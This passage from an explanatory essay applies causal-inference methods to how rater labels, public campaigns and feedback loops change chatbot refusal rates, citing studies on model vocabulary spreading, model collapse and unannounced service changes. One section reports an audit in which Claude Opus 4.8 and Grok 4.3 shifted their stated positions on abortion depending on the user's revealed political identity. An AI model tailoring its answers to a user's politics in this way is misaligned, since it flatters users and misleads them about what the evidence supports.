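Q(a, b) = Σ F(a, m₁, m₂) × G(b, m₁, m₂), summed over m₁ and m₂, where

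F(a, m₁, m₂) = Σₗ E[Y | a, m₁, m₂, l] × P(l | a, m₁)

G(b, m₁, m₂) = P(m₁ | b) × Σₗ P(m₂ | b, m₁, l) × P(l | b, m₁).

F is the average outcome when someone sets the labels in both rounds, and G is how common each history of labels would be under status b. If 1 means a campaign and 0 means none, the indirect effect is Q(1, 1) − Q(1, 0) and the direct effect is Q(1, 0) − Q(0, 0).

Suppose that in each round a campaign raises the share of comparisons favouring refusal by 20 points, and also adds 5 points to refusals through the system prompt. Each extra point in the labels adds 0.3 points to refusals, so the first model refuses 5 + 6 = 11 points more. Raters get used to this, and each of those points adds 0.2 to the next round's labels, which rise by 22.2 points in all. The developer builds the second model on the first and retains 40% of the first model's change. The second model's refusals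 therefore rise by

5 + (0.3 × 22.2) + (0.4 × 11) = 16.06 points.

By the g-formula, 7 of these points are direct and 9.06 come through the labels. An analyst who compared only markets whose first models refused equally often would find 5 direct points and 6 through the labels, and would miss the rest. The 9.06 also includes 0.3 points that began with the system prompt. The prompt bypassed the raters in the first round, but it made the first model refuse more, which changed what raters considered normal in the next round.

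VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen say analysts should draw the mediator's whole history at once. In a hypothetical case, a tenth of markets have strict labels for three rounds running, the others never do, and refusals rise only after three strict rounds. Drawing whole histories gives 10% of markets three strict rounds, but drawing each round separately gives only 0.1% of markets three strict rounds, so the effect almost disappears.

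The method needs records of the treatment, the labels and the outputs from every round in many markets. It assumes that, given the record so far, no hidden cause connects any two of these in any round. The method can handle confounders that past outputs have changed, provided the analyst has measured them. *Continuous-time mediation analysis for repeatedly measured mediators and outcomes* (2024) instead assumes that the outcome never affects later mediators, which rules out the loop.

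In *Mediation analysis for a survival outcome with time-varying exposures, mediators, and confounders*, Lin, Young and colleagues (2016) applied a version of the formula to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. They estimated that 7.9% of the effect of heavy smoking on mortality came through coronary artery disease (95% interval 1.4% to 19.3%). Nobody has comparable long-term records on AI developers.

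### Equations for a settled system

Analysts can also keep the cycle and treat the model as a set of equations that must all hold at once, typically because the system has settled. In the worked example, solving Y = 0.030 + 0.3Y gives the long-run effect of 0.043 without working through the rounds. The two equations for sales and refusals were a model of this kind. This approach needs only a snapshot of settled systems, plus something that identifies each equation separately, such as a rival's price cut. Analysts do not include past outputs as confounders, because they assume that a settled system's history no longer matters. That assumption fails if old outputs still affect opinions or training text.

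Such equations can have no solution, or several, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. An intervention can also turn a model with one solution into a model with none. For example, suppose raters always want the next model to refuse 5 points more than the current one, while managers cut refusals by a quarter of their current rate. Then

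R = R + 5 − 0.25R,

and the refusal rate settles at 20%. If the managers stop intervening, the equation becomes R = R + 5, which no number satisfies. In the dated version, refusals would climb by 5 points a round until the model refused everything.

Before using the equations, an analyst has to know whether the system settles, because even a unique solution can be misleading. If the feedback factor in the worked example were 1.5 instead of 0.3, the equation would give 0.030 / (1 − 1.5) = −0.060. This has the wrong sign, since the actual values over successive rounds would be 0.030, 0.075, 0.143 and upwards.

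### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) answer that question for a general class of models in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if it changes what it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

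They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss is the error that training minimises. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the worked example, each round shrinks the distance to 0.3 of its previous size.

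If people's feedback changes abruptly in response to the model, retraining may never reach a stable model. Suppose users want refusals whenever the current model refuses less than half the time, and want answers otherwise. A developer that fitted the latest feedback exactly would alternate forever between a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing.

The theorem does not cover chatbots, because the loss of a large neural network lacks the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states that if any of the conditions fails, retraining may still converge but is not guaranteed to. The framework also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but pages written by older models stay online and people remember what those models told them.

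A model may be stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it, and still serve people badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which, when each model is tested on the data it produces, the only stable model has the largest error. So a developer whose model has stopped changing can't conclude that it has learned what users want.

### Evidence that models change writing and opinions

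Models' influence is easiest to trace in vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The study attributed the rise to ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, built from a weighted mix of comparison series. The review also cites evidence that the overuse comes from training on human feedback. If so, raters' word preferences have spread through a model into other people's speech.

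*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words favoured by language models had become moderately more common in unscripted spoken English. Some of these words were already becoming more common, so the models may only have accelerated the change. The paper also suggests that sharper rises in written English come mostly from people writing with the models, rather than from changes in how they write on their own.

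Models' effect on writing is uneven. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) measured how often 56 words that models overuse appeared in 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. By 2024, their frequency was about 14% above its earlier trend. Relative to comparison words, it rose about 29% in the one-third of sites where people edited answers least, and did not change in the one-third where people edited most. Liu could not observe who had used a model. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the use of slightly over a thousand words, a tiny part of the vocabulary of scientific papers, has shifted.

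A person can pick up a model's words without its opinions, but there is some evidence about opinions too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions and a chatbot turned each view into a paragraph. Participants could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. The paragraphs may have been accurate, or people may have accepted wording that was close enough. Either way, a model wrote almost all of the text that a reader would take for a citizen's own view.

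*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how writing with an AI assistant could change people's opinions. People who used one spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and extending the assistant's. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants shifted both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examined real chatbot conversations and found that the range of concepts in them narrowed when new model versions came out. The paper describes this as partial support for its theory that feedback between people and models entrenches beliefs. But a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, which could narrow the conversations without changing anyone's beliefs.

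### Model-written text and labels in training data

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. This figure does not measure how much of a model's training signal comes from its own earlier outputs, because developers filter web text and much of the AI text that remains will come from other companies' models. A group that influences one developer may therefore also reach that developer's rivals through the web.

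Developers also add model-generated data on purpose, as when Anthropic has Claude rank answers. Model outputs can also get into human-labelled data by accident. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model. The task was small and involved writing, so the rate could be quite different for raters who only choose between two answers.

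Early research on these loops studied their effect on model quality. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the previous one's output and found that rare content disappeared and errors accumulated, which they called *model collapse*. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse depended on discarding the old data. When they added each generation's output to the original human data, performance did not collapse, and in a simple regression model the error stayed below a fixed limit regardless of the number of rounds. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied with a theoretical setting in which even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving a model.

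Keeping the old data also makes a model slower to respond when people change their minds, as with the Chinese state's old articles. If a developer adds an equal-sized batch each round, the newest batch is half of the data in round two but a tenth in round ten.

### Preferences that the model has already changed

Surveys of what people want from AI now mostly reach people who have encountered it. Suppose a company's lawyers raise its chatbot's refusal rate on dieting questions from 20% to 40%. As parents get used to the refusals, their support for them rises from 50% to 56%. An analyst who compared surveys and models from before and after the change would see both support and refusals rise, and might credit parents with the 20-point increase in refusals. This would be spurious responsiveness, because the parents caused none of that increase.

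The parents' new views can then affect the next model. With the overall pass-through of 5% from the earlier example, their 6-point shift would add 0.3 points to its refusal rate. This increase would be a real response to parents' views, but also an indirect effect of the lawyers' decision, which caused the shift in those views. Estimates of the parents' influence and the lawyers' influence would both include the 0.3 points, so adding the estimates would count the effect twice.

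Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. If nurses use a chatbot every day and parents rarely do, nurses' opinions may move towards the model's answers. A survey would then show that the model matches nurses' opinions better than parents', even though it learned nothing from nurses. Written comments are even less reliable than surveys. A developer that invites public comments on its behaviour policy may receive paragraphs that its own model wrote and the senders barely changed.

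Surveying people before a release ensures that the new model did not shape their answers, but it does not remove the previous model's influence. People who have never used a chatbot offer only a partial comparison, since they differ from users in other ways and also read model-written pages. To estimate how much a new shift in opinion affects the next model, an analyst has to adjust for the previous model's outputs, which requires its answers to the same prompts, collected before the developer withdrew it.

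## Estimating paths from vendor switches, releases and policy changes

An outsider who has saved a model's answers to the same prompts every month can treat a sudden change at the model's developer as an experiment. Suppose the developer replaces its annotation supplier with one that has many more nurses among its raters. If nurses' preferences affect the model, its answers to medical questions should change once the developer trains on the new labels, while its answers on subjects where nurses have no particular view should stay the same. Economists call this a *natural experiment* because ordinary events, rather than a researcher, decide who gets the treatment.

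An event can isolate the path through annotators only if it has a known date and changes the raters without changing the developer's other inputs. The analyst also needs answers to the same prompts from before and after that date, and a comparison that the event did not affect, such as other topics, other countries or another company's model. Few events meet these conditions. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it restored a whole earlier model, which removed the ratings signal, the memory changes and the newer data together. Executive Order 14319 has an exact date, but it covers every developer that sells language models to the US government, leaving few comparable American companies unaffected.

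### One vendor switch and three calculations

Suppose the switch raises nurses' share of the annotators from 5% to 25%. An outsider has the model's refusal rates from May and July, with questions about computer security as the comparison:

| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Security questions | 12% | 10% | −2 points |

An *interrupted time series* uses only the medical questions. The analyst fits a trend to the months before the switch and compares July's figure with the one the trend predicts. If medical refusals had been falling by half a point a month, the trend predicts 29% for July, and the estimated effect is −7 points. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened in June. Trends predict chatbot behaviour poorly, because it often jumps when a company releases a new version and then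 changes little until the next one. A year of monthly readings that spans two releases may therefore contain only two real changes.

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the comparison topics:

(22 − 30) − (10 − 12) = −6 points.

This estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the switch, medical refusals would have fallen by the same 2 points as security refusals. But those 2 points were a sixth of security refusals, and medical refusals might also have fallen by a sixth, from 30% to 25%. The switch would then account for only 3 points. Records from earlier releases can help the analyst choose between these assumptions. The estimate also assumes that the new raters have no influence on the comparison topics. If the nurses caused 1 point of the fall in security refusals, subtracting the full 2 points understates their effect on medical refusals by 1 point, and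 the true figure is −7.

To get an effect per nurse, so to speak, the analyst can use the switch as an *instrumental variable*. This is something that changes the cause of interest and affects the outcome in no other way, as a rival's price cut might do for a chatbot company's sales. The estimate is the switch's effect on refusals divided by its effect on the nurses' share:

−6 / 20 = −0.3 points of refusals for each point of share.

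The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that the switch affects refusals only through the nurses' share. The division magnifies any violation of it. Suppose something else that happened in June lowered medical refusals by 1 point. With a 20-point rise in the nurses' share, the estimate is off by 0.05. With a 2-point rise, it would be off by 0.5, more than the estimate itself.

Asking ten thousand prompts instead of one thousand would measure the −6 more precisely, but there would still be only one switch. A better check is to repeat the subtraction for earlier releases, when the developer kept the same supplier. If medical and security refusals often moved apart by 5 or 6 points at those releases, a 6-point gap after the switch is not unusual.

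### What else changes with the supplier

The exclusion restriction is hard to believe for a change of supplier. A new supplier trains raters with its own materials, so their instructions may change even if the developer's policy does not. Pay may also differ, and raters paid a fixed sum per task have a reason to hurry. A refusal takes less time to judge than a page of medical advice. The developer may also want different work, such as written corrections instead of choices between two answers, and may have hired nurses for that purpose.

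A change of base model is probably the worst of these problems. Developers collect new labels partly to train new models, so the first model trained on the nurses' labels may also be the first with a new base. If the new base alone lowered medical refusals by 4 points more than security refusals, the nurses would account for only 2 of the 6 points, and the estimate would shrink to −0.1 per point of share.

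Even if the switch changed none of this, it would replace individual annotators as well as change the share of nurses, and a few prolific newcomers could produce the whole result. The −0.3 would also measure an effect of recruitment rather than responsiveness.

The best-known real vendor switch followed Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, for about $14 billion in June 2025. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with the company. Meta's rivals had an obvious reason to leave, because their labelling tasks could reveal their research plans to Meta. This reason was unrelated to how often their models refused requests, so the departures are attractive as a natural experiment.

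The dates of the departures are unclear, though. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had begun to reduce its use of Scale before the deal. Large developers buy from several suppliers at once, and freelancers can work for more than one of them, so leaving Scale may not have changed the raters much. An analyst would need the date when each company first released a model trained on the replacement labels, and answers to the same prompts from before and after that release, but the news reports about the departures include neither.

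### Service changes that nobody announced

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the system stayed the same on days when the company announced nothing. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested this by querying five chatbot configurations through their ordinary consumer interfaces twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. They were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each time, the chatbots scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country and rated 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, giving 16,500 judgements in total.

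Three services changed during the month:

| Chatbot | When | What changed | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September | Scores for presidential actions moved closer to zero (average size 3.20 before, 2.50 after), and confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed option, and a day later a missing one |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms got lower and less contested ratings | A later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
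| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | The share of actions scored zero rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, from 2.5% or less | Nothing |

Someone who tested Opus 5 on 16 September and again on 23 September would have found it more decisive the second time. They could have attributed the change to any event of that week, such as the release of Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it, but Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

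Such episodes can also distort a comparison series. Suppose an analyst used Opus 5 at its lower effort setting as the comparison for Mistral's change of 27 September. Because the five unusual days all fell before the change, the average size of Opus's scores rises from about 2.5 before it to 2.8 after. Difference-in-differences then puts the effect on Mistral's scores at about −1.0, although they changed by only −0.7. The extra 0.3 comes from what may have been a temporary fault in another company's product.

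Frequent measurement helps distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. Vasilyev's daily figures show a single step in Mistral's answers, which looked like steady drift when averaged over all pairs of days. Prompts also have to be kept the same in detail, including the order of any lists. The chatbots' scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions, probably because the list of actions came in a new order each day.

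Mistral moved its customers to the new system in phases from 14 September. An auditor with many accounts could have sent the same prompts on the same day to accounts that had moved and accounts still waiting, then compared the responses. The waiting accounts would be a much better comparison than another company's chatbot, provided that Mistral did not choose the order of the accounts for reasons related to their use.

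Few records of this kind exist for earlier periods. Vasilyev mentions one by Cen and colleagues, who questioned twelve models nearly every day leading up to the 2024 US presidential election. The answers sometimes changed gradually and sometimes abruptly, and some of the abrupt changes didn't match any known update. The election was about seven months before Meta invested in Scale.

An analyst could avoid many unannounced changes by using dated versions of a model through a developer's API. Timoneda (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of six systems in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations. But an API may leave out the system prompt and filters that ordinary users encounter.

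In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity, asked a question on a subject such as abortion or climate change, and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers, while each of the other five systems declined in at least 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Random assignment shows that the user's stated identity caused this difference in Claude's answers. The experiment does not show why the systems behave this way, because it did not vary the raters or any other input to training.

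The audit does show how a series of averages can hide a change. Timoneda had also run the abortion script on xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026, before the preregistered study, and compared it with Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with refusals counted as 5, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to the same users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often they had pressed, while it still accommodated conservatives. Tests that used only anonymous prompts could have missed this, because Grok 4.3 almost never took a position on abortion with users who had said nothing about themselves.

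Timoneda cannot say whether xAI intended the change. The comparison has only one measurement before the change and one after, with an unknown number of alterations in between, so researchers cannot use it to project a trend or isolate a path. They also cannot take more measurements of Grok 3, because it is no longer available.

### Why a shock to the treatment is not enough

Some events change what a group wants rather than who rates the answers. For example, press reports or a campaign might make parents more worried about dieting advice. If the labels became stricter and refusals rose, that alone would not show that the parents' worry raised refusals through the labels.

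Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an *intermediate outcome test*. They reviewed 487 empirical articles from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested a mechanism, about 40% used this test and only 10% used formal mediation analysis. In one example, an experiment in Chile sent randomly chosen students to a museum about the victims of Pinochet's dictatorship. The students came out with stronger emotions and more support for democratic institutions, and the researchers interpreted the emotions as an important path from the visit to the support.

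The test can fail in both directions because the treatment may move the mediator differently in different places. Suppose a campaign makes labels strict in 30 of 100 markets and, through a backlash, lenient in another 30. Its average effect on labels is zero. But suppose also that strict labels add 20 points to refusals in the first 30 markets, while the developer ignores labels in the other 30. The campaign then raises average refusals through the labels by

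(0.30 × 20) − (0.30 × 0) = 6 points.

Now suppose it makes labels strict in 30 markets, and the developer ignores labels in all of them. The average effect on labels is large, but the change in labels does not affect the model. Imai and colleagues showed for linear models that randomising only the treatment does not determine the sign of the indirect effect, and Blackwell and colleagues proved the same without assuming linearity.

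Many researchers defend the test as a way to rule mechanisms out, but this works only if the treatment never moves the mediator in opposite directions in different cases, an assumption they rarely state. If the campaign makes labels strict in 5% of markets and lenient in none, its effect through the labels cannot exceed 5 points in either direction, because refusals in those markets can change by at most 100 points. If it changes labels in no market, that effect is zero. Even under this assumption, the sign of any nonzero effect remains unknown. Assuming that strict labels raise refusals on average does not settle it, because that average covers all markets, while the indirect effect depends only on those whose labels the campaign changed.

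Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, ask an easier question, which is whether a mediator explains the whole effect. If it does, the treatment cannot change the outcome for anyone whose mediator stays the same. Suppose a lottery assigns a campaign to half of a large number of markets, and that it can only make labels stricter. The results, scaled to 100 markets on each side, are:

| | No campaign | Campaign |
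|---|---|---|
| Markets with lenient labels | 60 | 40 |
| Of those, markets that refuse over 30% of prompts | 5 | 15 |

The 40 markets with lenient labels during the campaign would have had lenient labels without it too. At most 5 of them would have had refusal rates above 30% without the campaign, and 15 did with it. So in at least 10 of the 40, the campaign raised refusals by some route other than the labels. This calculation doesn't require the labels to be as good as randomly assigned, so it is much safer than the mediation formula.

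Kwon and Roth's main application uses an experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which researchers told some married men that other men were more open to women working outside the home than the participants had thought. More of these men signed their wives up for a job-search service, and more of the wives later applied for jobs. Kwon and Roth reject the idea that the service explains the whole effect. Among couples who would not have signed up either way, the information led at least 11% of the wives to apply. In a second application, to therapy for new mothers, neither of two proposed mediators could explain the effect alone, but the data were consistent with the two explaining it together. This result does not rule out other paths.

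### Instruments for the mediator

To estimate how much the labels contribute, an analyst needs something that changes the labels independently of the campaign. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) notes that a treatment is a valid instrument for the mediator only if it has no direct effect on the outcome. The campaign can't be assumed to meet this condition, because the size of its direct effect is part of what the analyst is estimating.

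*Direct and Indirect Treatment Effects* (Frölich and Huber, 2014) therefore uses two instruments, one for the treatment and one for the mediator. One application concerns how much of education's effect on health runs through income. Changes in compulsory schooling laws shift education, and windfalls such as lottery wins shift income. Hidden causes may link education, income and health, as long as they are unrelated to the instruments. The windfalls must also affect health only through income, and either the instruments or the hidden causes must push people in a consistent direction. The results then apply to people whose schooling the law changed, who may differ from everyone else. If the treatment is instead a campaign whose locations are chosen at random, the analyst needs only the instrument for the mediator.

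School holidays might serve as an instrument for parents' labels. They fall in different weeks in different countries, and parents who rate answers from home probably rate fewer when their children are off school. A labelling round during the holidays would then contain fewer labels from parents, for reasons unrelated to company policy. But teenagers may also use chatbots differently during the holidays. If their thumbs-down clicks enter training in the same months, the holidays affect refusals by a second route and the instrument is invalid.

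Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, uses differences in how strongly a randomised treatment moves the mediator, so the method doesn't need an outside event. Suppose a campaign raises the share of comparisons favouring refusal by 20 points in markets with many parents among the raters and by 5 points in markets with few. Refusals rise by 11 points in the first kind of market and by 5 in the second. The change in labels is 15 points larger in the first kind of market and the rise in refusals is 6 points larger, which gives 0.4 points of refusals per point of labels. The labels therefore account for 8 of the 11 points in the first kind of market and 2 of the 5 in the second, leaving a direct effect of 3 points in both.

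This calculation assumes that the direct effect and the effect of each point in the labels are the same in both kinds of market. That is doubtful here, because a country with many parents among its raters may also have many among its customers, who may complain. If complaints added 3 points in those markets, the true effect of the labels would be 0.2 per point, half the estimate. Small also provides a sensitivity analysis for violations of this assumption.

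The ideal instrument would set the mediator to a chosen value. Frölich and Huber call such an instrument "perfect" and say economists rarely find one. An AI developer already has one, because it decides which labels to train on.

### Retraining on stored labels

In the earlier example of a campaign by parents, the model refused 39% of the test prompts. The analyst had to infer that it would have refused 31% if the campaign had gone ahead but the raters had labelled as they would have without it. Outsiders never see that combination of treatment and mediator. A developer can produce it by saving labels from before the campaign and training on them afterwards.

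The developer first stores a set of prompts, the pairs of answers that raters compared, and the raters' choices. After the campaign, raters from the same pool judge the same pairs again. The developer then trains copies of one base model, some with its current behaviour policy, reward weights and system prompt, and some with those it used before the campaign. These copies would give the developer all four refusal rates in that example. The labels' effect under the current settings is 8 points (39% minus 31%). Because the developer observes the 31% directly, it can calculate this effect without the cross-world assumption.

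This works only if the stored labels match what raters would have said after the campaign period without the campaign. Other news can change opinions in the meantime, so the developer can check by asking raters in a country the campaign did not reach to judge the same pairs again. If their support for refusal rose by 5 points, then about 5 points of the 20-point shift in the campaign country's labels probably have another cause. Likewise, a difference between the old and new settings counts as an effect of the campaign only if the campaign caused it.

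If the campaign also led the developer to rewrite its rule on dieting, the new labels reflect both the raters' changed opinions and their changed instructions. To separate the two, the developer can have a random half of the raters judge the stored pairs under the old instructions. Training a third copy of the model on those labels would show how much of the 8 points came from the raters' changed opinions.

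Reusing the same pairs keeps the comparison fair but makes the training less realistic. The answers in those pairs came from an older model, whereas a developer preparing a release would ask raters to label answers from its current one. If the current model never gives the kind of diet advice that parents objected to in the stored pairs, labels on those pairs may have less effect than fresh labels would.

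Training runs also differ by chance. Suppose refusal rates vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With four runs on each set of labels, the standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.4 points.

An effect of 8 points would be unmistakable, but reliably detecting one of 2 points would take around 16 runs on each side, which a developer could probably afford only on a small model. The developer would then have to assume that a large model responds to labels in the same way.

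Copies that stay inside the company also have no users, so the experiment measures only the first round of any feedback loop. If a stricter model would change what raters and customers expect, the long-run effect could be larger or smaller than 8 points.

A developer could use the same method to measure the effect of changing raters in the vendor-switch example. It would give the old and new suppliers' raters the same pairs and instructions, then train copies of the new base model on each set of labels. If the copies' refusal rates on medical questions differed by 2 points, the change of raters would account for 2 of the 6 points, and the outsider's estimate of −0.3 per point of share would be three times the correct size.
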